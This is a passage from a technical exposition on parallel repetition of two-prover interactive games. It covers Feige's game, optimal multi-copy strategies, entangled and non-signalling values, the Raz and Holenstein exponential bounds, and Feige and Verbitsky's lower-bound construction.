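The provers can group the n games into pairs, 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, and use Feige's two-game strategy in each pair. They win each pair with probability 1/2. Different pairs use different coins, so the provers win all n/2 pairs with probability 2^(−n/2). With ten games, they win all ten with probability 1/32 instead of 1/1,024.

To see why no strategy does better, let m = n/2 and suppose the provers won all n games. Then exactly one of them passed in each game. Let I be the set of games in which Alice passed. Bob must have named Alice's bit correctly in every game in I, and Alice must have named Bob's bit correctly in every other game. Together they correctly named n bits, each of which only the other prover could see.

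Alice's bits are fair coin tosses, and Bob's answers carry no information about them, so if he names k of her bits, he gets them all right with probability 2^(−k). The probability that Bob names Alice's bits in exactly the games in I and gets them all right is therefore 2^(−|I|) times the probability that he names her bits in exactly those games. The same holds for Alice and the games outside I.

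Schmidt and colleagues add up the winning probability over all possible sets I, in three groups:

- If I contains more than m games, Bob has to name at least m + 1 bits. These sets contribute at most 2⁻ᵐ/2 times the probability that Bob names more than m bits.
- If I contains fewer than m games, Alice has to name at least m + 1 bits. These sets contribute at most 2⁻ᵐ/2 times the probability that Alice names more than m bits.
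- If I contains exactly m games, each prover names m bits. The contribution is at most 2⁻ᵐ times the probability that Bob names m bits, and also at most 2⁻ᵐ times the probability that Alice does. It is therefore at most the average of these two bounds, which is 2⁻ᵐ/2 times the sum of the two probabilities.

The contributions add up to at most 2⁻ᵐ/2 times the sum of the probability that Bob names at least m bits and the probability that Alice does. Each probability is at most 1, so the provers win with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. The pairing strategy reaches this limit because each prover always names exactly m bits, and Alice's guesses are all right exactly when Bob's are.

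The published proof handles sets of exactly m games differently, and one of its steps is wrong. It matches each game in I with a game outside I and divides the question combinations into two halves, according to whether the matched bits differ in an even or an odd number of places. It then bounds one half using Bob's answers and the other using Alice's. With Feige's two-game strategy, all eight winning combinations fall into the even half, but the paper's bound for that half is four. The averaging argument shows that the two halves together satisfy the combined bound, so the theorem is still correct.

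### Three games at once

If the provers play three games separately, they win them all with probability 1/8. If they use Feige's strategy for two of the games and play the third separately, the probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The strategy that Schmidt and colleagues give wins with probability 5/16:

- In game 1, Alice passes. Bob answers 1 if y₂ and y₃ are both 1, and 0 otherwise.
- In game 2, Bob passes. Alice answers 0 if x₁ and x₃ are both 0, and 1 otherwise.
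- In game 3, Alice passes if x₁ is 0 and answers 1 if x₁ is 1. Bob passes if y₂ and y₃ are both 1, and otherwise answers y₂.

In games 1 and 2 the roles are fixed, as in the two-game strategy. In game 3 they depend on the questions, so the provers risk both passing or both guessing. To avoid this, they use Bob's answer in game 1, which is a guess at x₁, because x₁ determines whether Alice passes in game 3. Bob chooses his role in game 3 as if his guess were right. If it is right, exactly one of them passes in game 3. If it is wrong, they have already lost the batch, whatever happens in game 3.

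The probability of winning all three games is a product of three factors.

The provers win game 1 if Bob's answer equals x₁. Since x₁ is a fair coin that Bob has not seen, this happens with probability 1/2.

Winning game 1 does not change the distribution of y₂ and y₃, because Bob's chance of being right in that game was the same whatever he answered. With probability 1/4, y₂ and y₃ are both 1. Then x₁ is also 1, so Alice correctly answers 1 in game 2. Otherwise x₁ is 0, so Alice answers x₃, which equals y₂ half the time. After winning game 1, the provers therefore win game 2 with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8.

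If the players win games 1 and 2, they win game 3 with probability 1. If x₁ is 1, then Bob passes, Alice answers 1, and y₃ is 1, so they win. If x₁ is 0, then Alice passes and Bob answers y₂, which is correct if it equals x₃. That was also the condition for winning game 2, so they win game 3 too.

The product is 1/2 × 5/8 × 1 = 5/16. In the last step of their calculation, Schmidt and colleagues write the probability of winning game 2 given wins in games 1 and 3. The product should instead contain the probability of winning game 3 given wins in games 1 and 2, which is the one they prove to be 1. The result is the same because the other probability is also 1.

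A direct count gives the same answer. The strategy ignores x₂ and y₁, which leaves four bits with 16 equally likely combinations, and the provers win on five of them:

| y₂, y₃ | x₁ must be | x₃ must be | Winning combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 |

This strategy wins both games 1 and 2 with probability 5/16, compared with 1/2 for Feige's two-game strategy, but whenever the provers win those two, they also win game 3. They win fewer games on average than they would by playing each game separately, about 1.3 per batch instead of 1.5. Games 1 and 2 each have a success rate of 1/2, but game 3 has only 5/16, because the provers win it only when they win all three.

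Schmidt and colleagues confirmed by an exhaustive computer search over strategies that the provers cannot do better than 5/16. Each prover receives one of eight lists of three bits and can reply to each list in 27 ways, so each has 27⁸ strategies, or about 280 billion. A search can avoid checking all of the roughly 8 × 10²² pairs of strategies because, once Alice's strategy is fixed, a computer can find Bob's best reply to each of his eight lists separately.

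### Entangled and non-signalling provers

Schmidt and colleagues showed that the value of a single copy of Feige's game rises from 1/2 for classical provers to 9/16 for provers who share an entangled state and to 2/3 for non-signalling provers. The quantum result was surprising because related games in which players guess each other's input have no quantum advantage, and Yuen had conjectured in 2016 that Feige's game has none either.

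The non-signalling behaviour is the simplest to describe. One of three things happens, each with probability 1/3:

- Alice passes and Bob names her bit correctly.
- Bob passes and Alice names his bit correctly.
- Neither passes and both name the wrong bit.

The provers lose only when both are wrong, so they win with probability 2/3. Alice passes, names Bob's bit, or names its opposite, each with probability 1/3. Her three answers are therefore equally likely whichever bit Bob has, and the same is true of his answers. Neither prover learns anything about the other's bit, but they win more often than a shared plan would allow.

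Entangled provers can partly imitate this. They share a pair of three-level quantum systems in a maximally entangled state, one system each. Each prover's question bit determines which of two measurements that prover makes, and the three possible results stand for the answers 0, 1 and "pass". Each answer again has probability 1/3. In the optimal strategy, when one prover passes, the other correctly names the passing prover's bit with probability 27/32, rather than with certainty as in the non-signalling case. The provers therefore win with probability 2 × 1/3 × 27/32 = 9/16.

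To prove that no entangled strategy does better, Schmidt and colleagues wrote the winning probability as a polynomial in the provers' measurements. They then used a computer to write 9/16 minus this polynomial exactly as a sum of squares. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the winning probability never exceeds 9/16. Paddock and Schmidt (2026), in *A commuting operator self-test for exact entanglement embezzlement*, note that the same limit holds in a broader mathematical model of entanglement, which requires only that the order of the two provers' measurements doesn't matter.

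The advantage of entanglement comes from choosing who guesses. If the verifier fixes the roles, so that Alice always guesses Bob's bit or Bob always guesses Alice's, entangled provers win with probability 1/2, the same as provers without entanglement. Entanglement can only help the provers arrange for one to pass when the other's guess is likely to be right, because it gives neither of them any information about the other's bit.

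It also makes them sometimes contradict each other. In the version where both provers make a statement about one of the coins, they could agree never to make different statements when they hold the same bit. Schmidt and colleagues prove that entangled provers who follow this rule win at most half the time.

The known values are:

| | One game | Two games | Three games | n games, n even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
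| Shared plan only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 2 to the power −n/2 |
| Shared entangled state | 9/16 | 1/2 | unknown | 2 to the power −n/2 |
| Any non-signalling behaviour | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 to the power −n/2 |

### Why the quantum advantage disappears with two games

The upper bound for an even number of games assumes only that neither prover's answers carry information about the other's bits, so it holds whether the provers choose their answers by a plan, by quantum measurement or by some hypothetical device. For two games, it limits any non-signalling strategy to a 1/2 chance of winning, and Feige's strategy reaches 1/2 with only a plan. The quantum value lies between the classical and non-signalling values, so it is also 1/2.

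If entangled provers play two games separately, using their best single-game strategy in each, they win both with probability 81/256, or about 0.32. Even non-signalling provers who do this win both with probability only 4/9. Both kinds of provers would do better with Feige's strategy.

An odd number of games is different because the provers cannot divide the guesses equally. Let wₖ be the probability that they win all n games with Bob naming k bits and Alice naming the other n − k. Bob gets k guesses right with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so he must name k bits with probability at least 2ᵏ × wₖ. These probabilities add up to at most 1. For three games this means that

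w₀ + 2w₁ + 4w₂ + 8w₃ ≤ 1.

The same reasoning for Alice gives

8w₀ + 4w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ ≤ 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives 9w₀ + 6w₁ + 6w₂ + 9w₃ ≤ 2. Every coefficient is at least 6, so the total winning probability is at most 2/6 = 1/3. Non-signalling provers can reach 1/3 by playing one game with their best single-game behaviour and the other two with Feige's strategy. Schmidt and colleagues state this value but omit the proof of the upper bound, which they say is similar to their other proofs.

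To reach 1/3, the provers must have Alice name two bits as often as Bob does, and they must agree each time on which of them it will be, without communicating. They have the same problem in a single game, where they must agree on who guesses. There the inequalities become w₀ + 2w₁ ≤ 1 and 2w₀ + w₁ ≤ 1, which limit their chance of success to 2/3. With two games, each prover can guess once, so they have nothing to coordinate and entanglement doesn't help.

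Given the bound of 1/3, the computer search only had to rule out a strategy that wins on exactly 21 of the 64 equally likely combinations of questions in three games. The strategy that wins with probability 5/16 wins on 20 of them, and winning on 22 would exceed the bound.

### Does entanglement help with three games?

The quantum value for three games lies between 5/16 and 1/3, a gap of 1/48. Entangled provers could use their best quantum strategy for one game and Feige's strategy for the other two, but they would win with probability 9/16 × 1/2 = 9/32, less than the 5/16 = 10/32 they can achieve without entanglement. Schmidt and colleagues therefore have no natural candidate for a better quantum strategy. They also know of no game in which a quantum advantage exists for one copy, disappears for two and returns for three, although the non-signalling advantage in Feige's game follows this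 pattern.

The question was still open in the February 2026 revision of their paper. Paddock and Schmidt returned to Feige's game in September 2026, but used only a single copy, as part of a larger game. More general results from the same year do not settle it either. Weisstein, in *Quantum Parallel Repetition*, reports that an AI-generated proof released by OpenAI in August established exponential decay for every two-prover game that entangled provers cannot win with certainty. Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, proves a bound with a better dependence on the single-game value. Both bounds contain an unspecified constant and are meant for long batches, so they cannot be used to determine whether the value for three games is above 5/16.

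### How many games does the verifier need?

Suppose the verifier wants at most a 1/128 chance that provers who share only a plan will win every game. Seven games are enough if the verifier plays them one after another or uses a fresh pair of provers for each. If the verifier sends all seven to the same two provers at once, they can use the 5/16 strategy on three games and split the other four into two pairs, winning each pair with probability 1/2. They then win all seven games with probability 5/16 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/64, ten times the target.

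The inequalities for three games extend to larger odd numbers of games. For seven games, they cap the provers' chance of winning all seven at 1/12. The exact chance is therefore between about 7.8% and 8.3%, while the multiplication rule gives 0.8%.

| Number of games | Chance of escape, independent games | Chance of escape, one parallel batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 5/16 |
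| 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | between 5/32 and 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| 7 | 1/128 | between 5/64 and 1/12 |
| 14 | 1/16,384 | 1/128 |

Fourteen parallel games reach the target exactly, but thirteen are not enough. With thirteen, the provers can play one group of three and five pairs, which gives them a chance of 5/16 × 1/32 = 5/512, or 1.25 times the target. More generally, to reduce the provers' chance of success to 2⁻ᵏ, for any k of at least 2, the verifier needs k independent games or 2k parallel ones. With 2k − 1 parallel games, the provers still have a chance of at least 1.25 × 2⁻ᵏ.

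Spreading the fourteen games over several rounds does not necessarily help. If the verifier plays seven rounds of two games each, the provers still win each round with probability 1/2 and all seven with probability 1/128, the same as with one game per round. To reduce this chance to 1/16,384, the verifier would have to play all fourteen games separately.

A verifier who suspects that the provers share an entangled state needs more sequential games but no more parallel ones. Entangled provers win seven sequential games with probability (9/16)⁷, about one in 56, and the verifier needs nine to bring their chance below 1/128. They win fourteen parallel games with probability exactly 1/128, the same as provers who share only a plan.

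## Why does linking answers help, and why does the value still fall to zero?

The chance of winning a whole batch is the product of the chances of winning each game, given wins in all the earlier ones. For the three strategies described so far, the factors are:

| Strategy | Game 1 | Game 2, after winning game 1 | Game 3, after winning both | Whole batch | Separate play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
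| Fortnow's game, two copies | 3/8 | 1 | | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Feige's game, two copies | 1/2 | 1 | | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Feige's game, three copies | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1 | 5/16 | 1/8 |

If the provers played the games separately, every factor would be 1/2. Linking their answers cannot raise the first factor above 1/2, but it raises the later ones.

The later factors can exceed val(G) even though the provers can't win any single coordinate with probability above val(G). That limit applies across all batches, whereas the later factors are calculated only over batches in which the provers have won every game so far. In the three-game strategy, they win game 2 with probability 5/8 after winning game 1 but only 3/8 after losing it, which averages 1/2. Winning a game doesn't help in a batch the provers have already lost, so they can win less often in those batches in exchange for winning more often in the others.

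The whole gain therefore comes from making wins coincide, which Fortnow's provers do even though they win each game less often as a result. If provers could make their wins coincide perfectly for any number of games, without lowering their success rate in each game, they would win all the games together with probability val(G), and repetition would not reduce their chance of success. Feige's provers achieve this for two games.

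### Where the obvious proof breaks down

To prove that the value of the batch is val(G)ⁿ, it would be enough to show that every factor is at most val(G). The natural attempt reuses the argument for val(Gⁿ) ≤ val(G), in which Alice and Bob put their real questions in one coordinate of a batch and fill the others with dummy questions. The second factor is the chance that the batch strategy wins game 2 given that it wins game 1. To win the single game that often, Alice and Bob would have to draw their dummies from batches in which the strategy wins game 1. If they could, the second factor could not exceed val(G), because no single-game strategy wins more often than that.

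In Feige's game, the provers cannot draw the dummy questions this way. Feige's strategy wins game 1 exactly when x₁ = y₂. If the provers plant the real questions in game 2, y₂ is Bob's real question and x₁ is one of Alice's dummies. To imitate a batch in which they win game 1, Alice would have to choose a dummy equal to a bit that only Bob has seen. She answers game 2 with that dummy, so she would name Bob's bit correctly every time instead of half the time.

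Winning game 1 implies only that Bob's question in game 2 equals Alice's question in game 1 (x₁ = y₂). Given this, the pair (x₂, y₂) still takes each of its four values with probability 1/4, so the distribution of the questions in game 2 is unchanged. A proof therefore has to consider the dummies as well as the planted pair.

Braverman and Garg (2014), in *Small value parallel repetition for general games*, illustrate the difficulty with a batch that the provers win exactly when all their questions add up to a multiple of some number M. Suppose M is 10 and every question is a random digit, so they win one batch in ten. If the real questions are 4 and 9, which add up to 13, the dummies' sum must end in 7. But Alice knows only the 4 and Bob only the 9, so for each of them, all ten possible last digits of the dummies' sum are equally likely. If they draw the dummies without regard to the real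 questions, the total is a multiple of 10 only one time in ten. In general, Braverman and Garg point out, drawing the dummies this way guarantees the provers no more than their chance of winning the whole batch, which may be exponentially small.

### Why the value tends to zero

Oleg Verbitsky proved in the 1990s that if val(G) is below 1, the value of Gⁿ tends to 0 as n grows. He derived this from a theorem about patterns in strings (Hązła, Holenstein and Rao, 2016, *Forbidden Subgraph Bounds for Parallel Repetition and the Density Hales-Jewett Theorem*).

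Suppose a game has r equally likely question pairs, numbered 1 to r. A batch of n games is then a string of n such numbers. A combinatorial line is a set of r strings that agree in some positions. In all the other positions, the first string has 1, the second has 2, and so on up to r. For r = 3, the pattern 2∗1∗ gives the line 2111, 2212, 2313. For any fixed fraction above zero, however small, the density Hales–Jewett theorem guarantees that every set containing at least that fraction of all strings of length n contains a complete line once n is large enough.

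Now suppose that, however large n is, some strategy wins at least 1% of all batches. For large enough n, the winning batches contain a line, and the provers can use it to win the single game every time:

1. They agree on the line beforehand.
2. Alice puts her real question in every position marked ∗ and her halves of the fixed pairs in the others. Bob does the same with his.
3. Each computes the answers for the whole batch and sends the one from the first position marked ∗.

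Whichever question pair the verifier draws, the batch lies on the line, so the provers win every game in it, including the one whose answers they send. This means val(G) = 1. Therefore, if val(G) is below 1, the value of the batch must eventually fall below 1%, and by the same argument below any positive threshold. Planting works here because the dummies are constants, so they don't depend on either prover's real question. A short reduction extends the proof to question pairs that are not equally likely.

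The proof guarantees only an extremely slow decline. For three question pairs, the best bound that Hązła and colleagues cite is of order 1/√(log* n), where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. Even when n is 2 to the power 65,536, a number with nearly 20,000 digits, log* n is only 5. With more question pairs, the guarantee is weaker still. But it depends only on the question pairs and n, so it holds for answers of any length and for val(G) as close to 1 as the question pairs allow.

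### Why the decline is exponential

Raz proved that if val(G) is 1 − ε for some positive ε, the value of the n-fold repetition is at most

(1 − ε³²) to the power Ω(n/log s),

where s is the number of possible answer pairs and Ω(n/log s) means at least some constant times n/log s. Holenstein simplified the proof and replaced the exponent 32 by 3. For a game of value 0.99, this makes a great difference, since ε³ is one in a million and ε³² is 10⁻⁶⁴.

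Both proofs depend on finding a game that the earlier wins barely affect. The pairing strategy for four copies of Feige's game shows why one might exist. Each factor is the provers' chance of winning a game given that they won the earlier ones. If the games are taken in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the factors are 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 1. Winning game 1 leaves the chance of winning game 3 at 1/2, so in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 the factors are 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1. The product is the same in any order, so each proof can use whichever order makes the most factors easy to bound.

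Suppose the provers win some m of the n games with probability p. Learning that they won these m games gives log(1/p) bits of information about the batch. Because the verifier draws the question pairs independently, the information about each pair adds up to at most this total. If p is 1/1,000 and 1,000 other games remain, the total is about ten bits, or at most about a hundredth of a bit per remaining pair on average. Holenstein's version of this argument implies that, for an average pair, the wins change the probability of any event by at most about √(10/1,000) = 0.1. With 100,000 games remaining, the limit is 0.01.

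An average question pair therefore looks almost the same after the wins as before. As Feige's game shows, this isn't enough, because the provers must also fill in the rest of the batch. In Holenstein's proof, they do so in three steps:

1. They use shared randomness to draw a common record. It contains both questions and both answers for each of the m games that they are supposed to have won, and one question from each remaining pair except the planted one. A coin toss decides whether it is Alice's question or Bob's.
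2. Alice fills in her missing questions at random, in a way that fits the record and her real question. Bob does the same on his side.
3. They apply the batch strategy and send their answers from the planted coordinate.

The record leaves out some questions so that the provers can choose them privately. In the example with random digits, suppose the provers win game 1 if they give the same answer. Alice answers with the last digit of the sum of her questions, and Bob answers with the digit he would have to add to his sum to make it end in 0. They then win game 1 exactly when the sum of all the questions is a multiple of 10. The proof has to cover even poor strategies like this one. If the record has 6 as both answers, Alice chooses her missing questions so that her sum ends in 6, and Bob chooses his so that his sum ends in 4. Neither needs to know the other's real question. As long as each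 has at least one question to fill in, they reproduce the winning batches exactly.

Alice and Bob can fill in the questions separately because the record contains at least one question from every pair other than the planted one, along with the answers that determine whether the provers won the m games. Given the record and the real questions, Alice's missing questions are independent of Bob's.

### How the provers agree on a record

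The correct distribution of the record may depend on the real questions. Holenstein gives an example in which each question pair contains a bit that both provers see, and they win one of the m games only if the sum of these bits over the whole batch is even. The bits in the record must then be consistent with the bit in the planted pair. This is not a problem, because Alice and Bob both know that bit and can take it into account.

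A problem arises only if the record depends on something only one of them knows, as in Feige's game. The information argument applies again. The wins and the recorded answers together supply at most log(1/p) + m log s bits, spread over n − m possible places for the real questions. For an average place, the record therefore depends only slightly on Bob's question once Alice's is known, and vice versa, so the distributions that Alice works out from x and Bob from y are both close to the correct one.

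They still need to draw the same record from slightly different distributions. They use a shared random list, where each entry contains a possible record and a number between 0 and 1. Each prover takes the first entry whose number is smaller than the probability he or she assigns to that record. If Alice gives two possible records probabilities of 50% and 50%, and Bob gives them 60% and 40%, they choose the same record at least 82% of the time. If they drew separately, they would agree only half the time. Holenstein used this method to replace a large part of Raz's original proof.

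The provers can now play the single game almost as well as the batch strategy plays the planted game after the m wins. Since they can't beat val(G), some game j among the remaining ones satisfies

Pr[win game j | win the m games] ≤ val(G) + 15 √((m log s + log(1/p)) / (n − m)).

For two copies of Feige's game, with m = 1, the second term is about 31, so the inequality gives no useful bound. No bound below 1 could hold here, because the conditional chance is 1. But with more than about 3,750 copies, the right-hand side falls below 1 if the provers win the first game with probability 1/2, so a win in that game cannot guarantee a win in every other game.

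Holenstein applies the inequality repeatedly, each time choosing the game with the lowest conditional chance. As long as the second term is at most ε/2, the next factor is at most 1 − ε/2. This works for about ε²n/(3,000 log s) games, and the remaining factors are at most 1. Multiplying them gives

val(Gⁿ) ≤ (1 − ε³/6,000) to the power n/log s.

Two of the three powers of ε come from the number of games for which the argument works, and the third comes from the factor for each game.

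The constants in the formula make the bound very loose in small examples. For Feige's game, where ε is 1/2 and s is 9, the formula guarantees a chance below 1/128 only after about 738,000 copies, although 14 copies already bring it down to 1/128. Holenstein did not try to optimize the constant 6,000. The theorem's strength is that it covers every two-prover game with a value below 1.

### Where the length of the answers comes in

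The term m log s accounts for the information that the answers to m games add to the record. The wins add at most about m bits, because at each stage the proof only has to consider strategies whose p is at least about 2⁻ᵐ. For any smaller p, the bound for that stage already holds. If each prover gives 100-bit answers, log s is 200, so the answers can add up to 200 times as much information as the wins. It then takes fewer games to reach the point where the provers can no longer reliably agree on a record.

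Sometimes the record can contain less. Building on work by Parnafes, Raz and Wigderson, Holenstein showed that it needs only enough information about the answers to keep Alice's missing questions independent of Bob's and to confirm that the provers won. In Feige's game, once the questions and the win are given, knowing who passed determines both answers. The record therefore needs one bit per game instead of log 9, or about 3.2 bits, and about 233,000 copies are enough to guarantee a chance below 1/128, instead of 738,000. If the verifier never compares the two answers, but judges each one separately given the questions, the record needs no answers at all. The bound then improves to (1 − ε²/6,000)ⁿ, which doesn't include log s.

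Holenstein found a similar bound, (1 − ε²/6,400)ⁿ, for non-signalling provers, where ε is now the gap between the non-signalling value and 1. These provers do not need a common record. If, given the earlier wins, each prover's answer in an average game depends only slightly on the other's question, a small correction removes this dependence and leaves a valid non-signalling behaviour for the single game.

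Braverman and Garg also get log s, but by a different method. They condition on winning the whole batch at once, and their record includes the answers to only some of the games. Including more answers weakens the link between the planted game's answers and the win, but it also makes the record depend more on the real questions, by an amount proportional to log s. They choose the number of recorded answers to balance the two effects. Feige and Verbitsky proved that any bound covering all games must depend on the answer length, though Rao removed this dependence for projection games.

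### Has anyone improved the general bound?

For games with a small value, Braverman and Garg did. Holenstein's formula never gives anything better than (1 − 1/6,000) to the power n/log s, even if the provers win a single game only once in a million attempts. Braverman and Garg proved that if val(G) is a sufficiently small number β, but at least 1/s, then

val(Gⁿ) ≤ β to the power Ω(n log(1/β)/log s).

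For example, if β is 1/√s, then log(1/β)/log s is 1/2, so the exponent is a constant times n. Repetition then works as well as the multiplication rule predicts, up to a constant factor in the number of games. They also showed that this bound is tight up to constants for small-value games in general.

For values close to 1, Holenstein's bound, with its exponent of 3, was still the best known in November 2026, according to *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (Suruga, 2026). Braverman and Garg noted in 2014 that the best counterexample, due to Raz, would still allow an exponent of 2.

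*Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (Song, 2026) extends the bound to stronger provers, who share an entangled state, with the same exponent of 3. OpenAI's proof for such provers had an exponent of 13. Jain gave a different proof in October and also considered verifiers who tolerate some losses. If the entangled value is 1 − ε, the provers' chance of winning at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the games still falls exponentially, again with an exponent of 3. So even if the provers link their answers to make wins coincide, they are unlikely to reach that score in a long batch.

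Suruga asked how much the provers could communicate before the exponential decline disappeared. Instead of sending c bits of messages, they can guess them using shared randomness and be right with probability 2⁻ᶜ, so communicating c bits can raise their chance of winning by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. In a long batch of n Feige games, their chance of winning without communication is about 2^(−n/2), so their chance still falls exponentially if they exchange any fixed amount below half a bit per game. With one bit per game they always win, because Alice can send Bob her questions and pass in every game.

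Suruga, who used ChatGPT to discover the main result, proved that there is an exact threshold rate of communication for every game in which each question pair has a winning answer. At any fixed rate below the threshold, the chance of winning every game falls exponentially, and at any fixed rate above it, the chance can approach 1. For Feige's game, the threshold is between half a bit and one bit per game.

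Much less is known about games with three or more provers. *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025) still gives Verbitsky's bound, which falls very slowly, as the only one for all such games. Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems*, improved on it for a large class of three-prover games, using a method that also gives a new proof for two provers. But their bound is one divided by a repeated logarithm of n, which is far weaker than the exponential bounds of Raz and Holenstein.

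## Must the number of repetitions grow with the length of the answers?

By Holenstein's bound, a verifier can reduce the value of any game from 3/4 to below 1/8 with a number of parallel copies proportional to log s, the length of the answers in one game. Feige and Verbitsky (1996) showed in *Error reduction by parallel repetition* that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because no fixed number of copies reduces the error of every two-prover game from one constant to another. As Holenstein states their result, for infinitely many s there is a game of value at most 3/4 whose value is still at least 1/8 after a number of copies proportional to log s / log log s.

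The abstract of the journal version, *Error Reduction by Parallel Repetition* (2002), describes the number of rounds that suffice in Raz's theorem as "inversely proportional to the answer length". This is easy to misread, because it is the exponent in Raz's bound, n/log s, that is inversely proportional to the answer length. The number of copies the verifier needs is therefore directly proportional to that length.

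The result is consistent with Raz's theorem, which lets the number of copies n depend on the game. For any game of value at most 3/4, some n brings the provers' chance of winning every copy below 1/8. But no single n works for all such games, because for every n there is a game of value at most 3/4 in which the provers can win all n copies with probability at least 1/8.

### A game about lists of questions

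Braverman and Garg describe Feige and Verbitsky's game with slightly different parameters. It depends on two whole numbers, k and r. The verifier draws x and y independently, each from the numbers 1 to k, and sends x to Alice and y to Bob. Each prover replies with a list of r numbers between 1 and k, and names one position in that list. There is also a large table, known to everyone, that marks certain pairs of lists as allowed. The provers win if:

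1. they name the same position;
2. Alice's list has x in that position, and Bob's list has y there;
3. the table allows Alice's list together with Bob's.

In a single game, each prover knows only one number that has to be in the list and must make up the other r − 1, but in a batch of r games, each prover's questions supply all r numbers. Alice writes down her r questions in order and sends this list in every game, naming position 1 in game 1, position 2 in game 2, and so on. Bob does the same with his questions. The named positions then match in every game, and each list has the right number in that position. They can lose only on the table check, which has the same result in all r games because the two lists never change.

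The provers therefore win all r games or none. Their two lists are random and independent, so their chance of winning is the fraction of all pairs that the table allows. If it allows half of them, the provers win all r games with probability 1/2, however large r is. These provers make their wins coincide perfectly in r games, as Feige's provers do in two.

The remaining step is to choose a table that makes the single game hard enough. If the table allowed every pair, the provers would always win. It must allow many pairs overall but give a prover who invents most of a list no good way to do so.

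### A small case

The construction already works with k = 2 and r = 2, where the questions are single bits and the lists are pairs of bits. Write the two possible questions as 0 and 1, and let the table be:

| Alice's list | Bob's list 00 | Bob's list 01 | Bob's list 10 | Bob's list 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | allowed | allowed | allowed | – |
| 01 | allowed | – | allowed | – |
| 10 | allowed | allowed | – | allowed |
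| 11 | – | allowed | – | allowed |

In a single game, Alice and Bob can both name position 1 and fill the other position with a 0. Each then sends 00 on question 0 and 10 on question 1. The table allows every pair of these answers except 10 with 10, so they lose only when both questions are 1 and win with probability 3/4.

They can't win every time. To do so, they would both have to name the same position whatever their questions. If it is position 1, Alice has one list starting with 0 and one starting with 1, and so does Bob, and the table would have to allow all four combinations. But whenever two rows start with different bits, the columns allowed in both rows all start with the same bit. For example, rows 00 and 10 share only columns 00 and 01. The same holds for the second bit, so the value is 3/4.

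If the provers played two copies separately, they would win both with probability 9/16. If each prover instead answers both games with the list of the two questions they received, they win both whenever the table allows that pair of lists, which happens with probability 10/16. For example, if Alice receives 1 and 0 and Bob receives 0 and 1, she sends 10 in both games and he sends 01. The table allows this pair, so they win both.

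The gain from 9/16 to 10/16 is small, and no other table of this size gives a larger one with this strategy. Rows 00 and 11 differ in both positions, so if they shared two allowed columns, the provers could win the single game every time. The two rows can therefore share at most one allowed column, which limits them to five allowed entries in total. The same is true of rows 01 and 10, so the whole table has at most ten. A larger gain requires longer lists and more possible questions.

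### Why one copy is hard to win

A block is the set of k² entries where some k rows and k columns of the table meet. Braverman and Garg show that if at most a fraction δ of the entries in every block are allowed, the value of the game is at most √δ.

In the first case, the provers always name the same position. Alice's list must contain her question in that position, so her k possible questions require k different lists. Bob also needs k different lists. Each of the k² question pairs then has its own entry in a single block, and the provers win with probability at most δ. Because the provers can choose the block, every block must satisfy the condition.

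The provers could also let the position depend on the question. They would lose on every question pair for which they name different positions, but the remaining pairs would be divided into smaller groups, and the table may allow every entry in a small group. If δ is 9/16, for example, the provers might use position 1 for three quarters of their questions and position 2 for the others. At best they would win on all the pairs in both groups, or 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8 of the total.

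To bound every such strategy, take one position and suppose that Alice names it for a fraction a of her questions and Bob for a fraction b of his. The pairs they win there make up at most a fraction ab of all question pairs, and also at most δ, because the lists in the group are all different and fit into one block. The smaller of ab and δ is at most √(δab), which is at most √δ × (a + b)/2. Over all positions, the a's and the b's each add up to 1, so the provers win with probability at most √δ. A table in which no block exceeds 9/16 therefore gives a value of at most 3/4.

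### How long do the answers have to be?

Braverman and Garg prove that such a table exists without writing one out. They fill a table at random, allowing each pair with low probability because they want a game with a small value. For a game of value at most 3/4, the same method works if each pair is allowed with probability 1/2.

About half the entries in each block are then allowed, and the chance that a given block exceeds 9/16 is at most e^(−k²/128). There are k^r possible lists on each side, so there may be as many as k^(2rk) blocks. If r is at most k/(256 ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm, the chance for each block is small enough relative to the number of blocks that some table allows at least half of all pairs overall but no more than 9/16 of any block.

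With this table, one copy has a value of at most 3/4 and r copies have a value of at least 1/2. The provers can divide 3r copies into three groups of r and win all of them with probability at least 1/8, which gives Holenstein's numbers.

Each prover's answer consists of r numbers of log k bits each and a position of log r bits, so

log s = 2(r log k + log r).

k only has to be larger than r by a factor that grows like ln k, so log k is close to log log s when the lists are long. This makes the number of copies r roughly log s / (2 log log s).

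| Copies (r) | Answer length, log s | (3/4)ʳ | Provers' chance of winning all r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 300 bits | 5.6% | at least 1/2 |
| 100 | about 3,700 bits | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | at least 1/2 |
| 1,000 | about 44,000 bits | 10⁻¹²⁵ | at least 1/2 |

Raz's theorem applies to each of these games, so the provers' chance of winning falls exponentially once the batch is long enough. But if n is a multiple of r, that chance is at least 2 to the power −n/r, so on average each copy multiplies it by at least 2 to the power −1/r. This lower bound is 0.933 for lists of ten numbers and 0.9993 for lists of a thousand. It approaches 1 as the lists get longer, although the value of a single game never exceeds 3/4. Therefore, no single factor below 1 per copy bounds the decay for all games of value at most 3/4.

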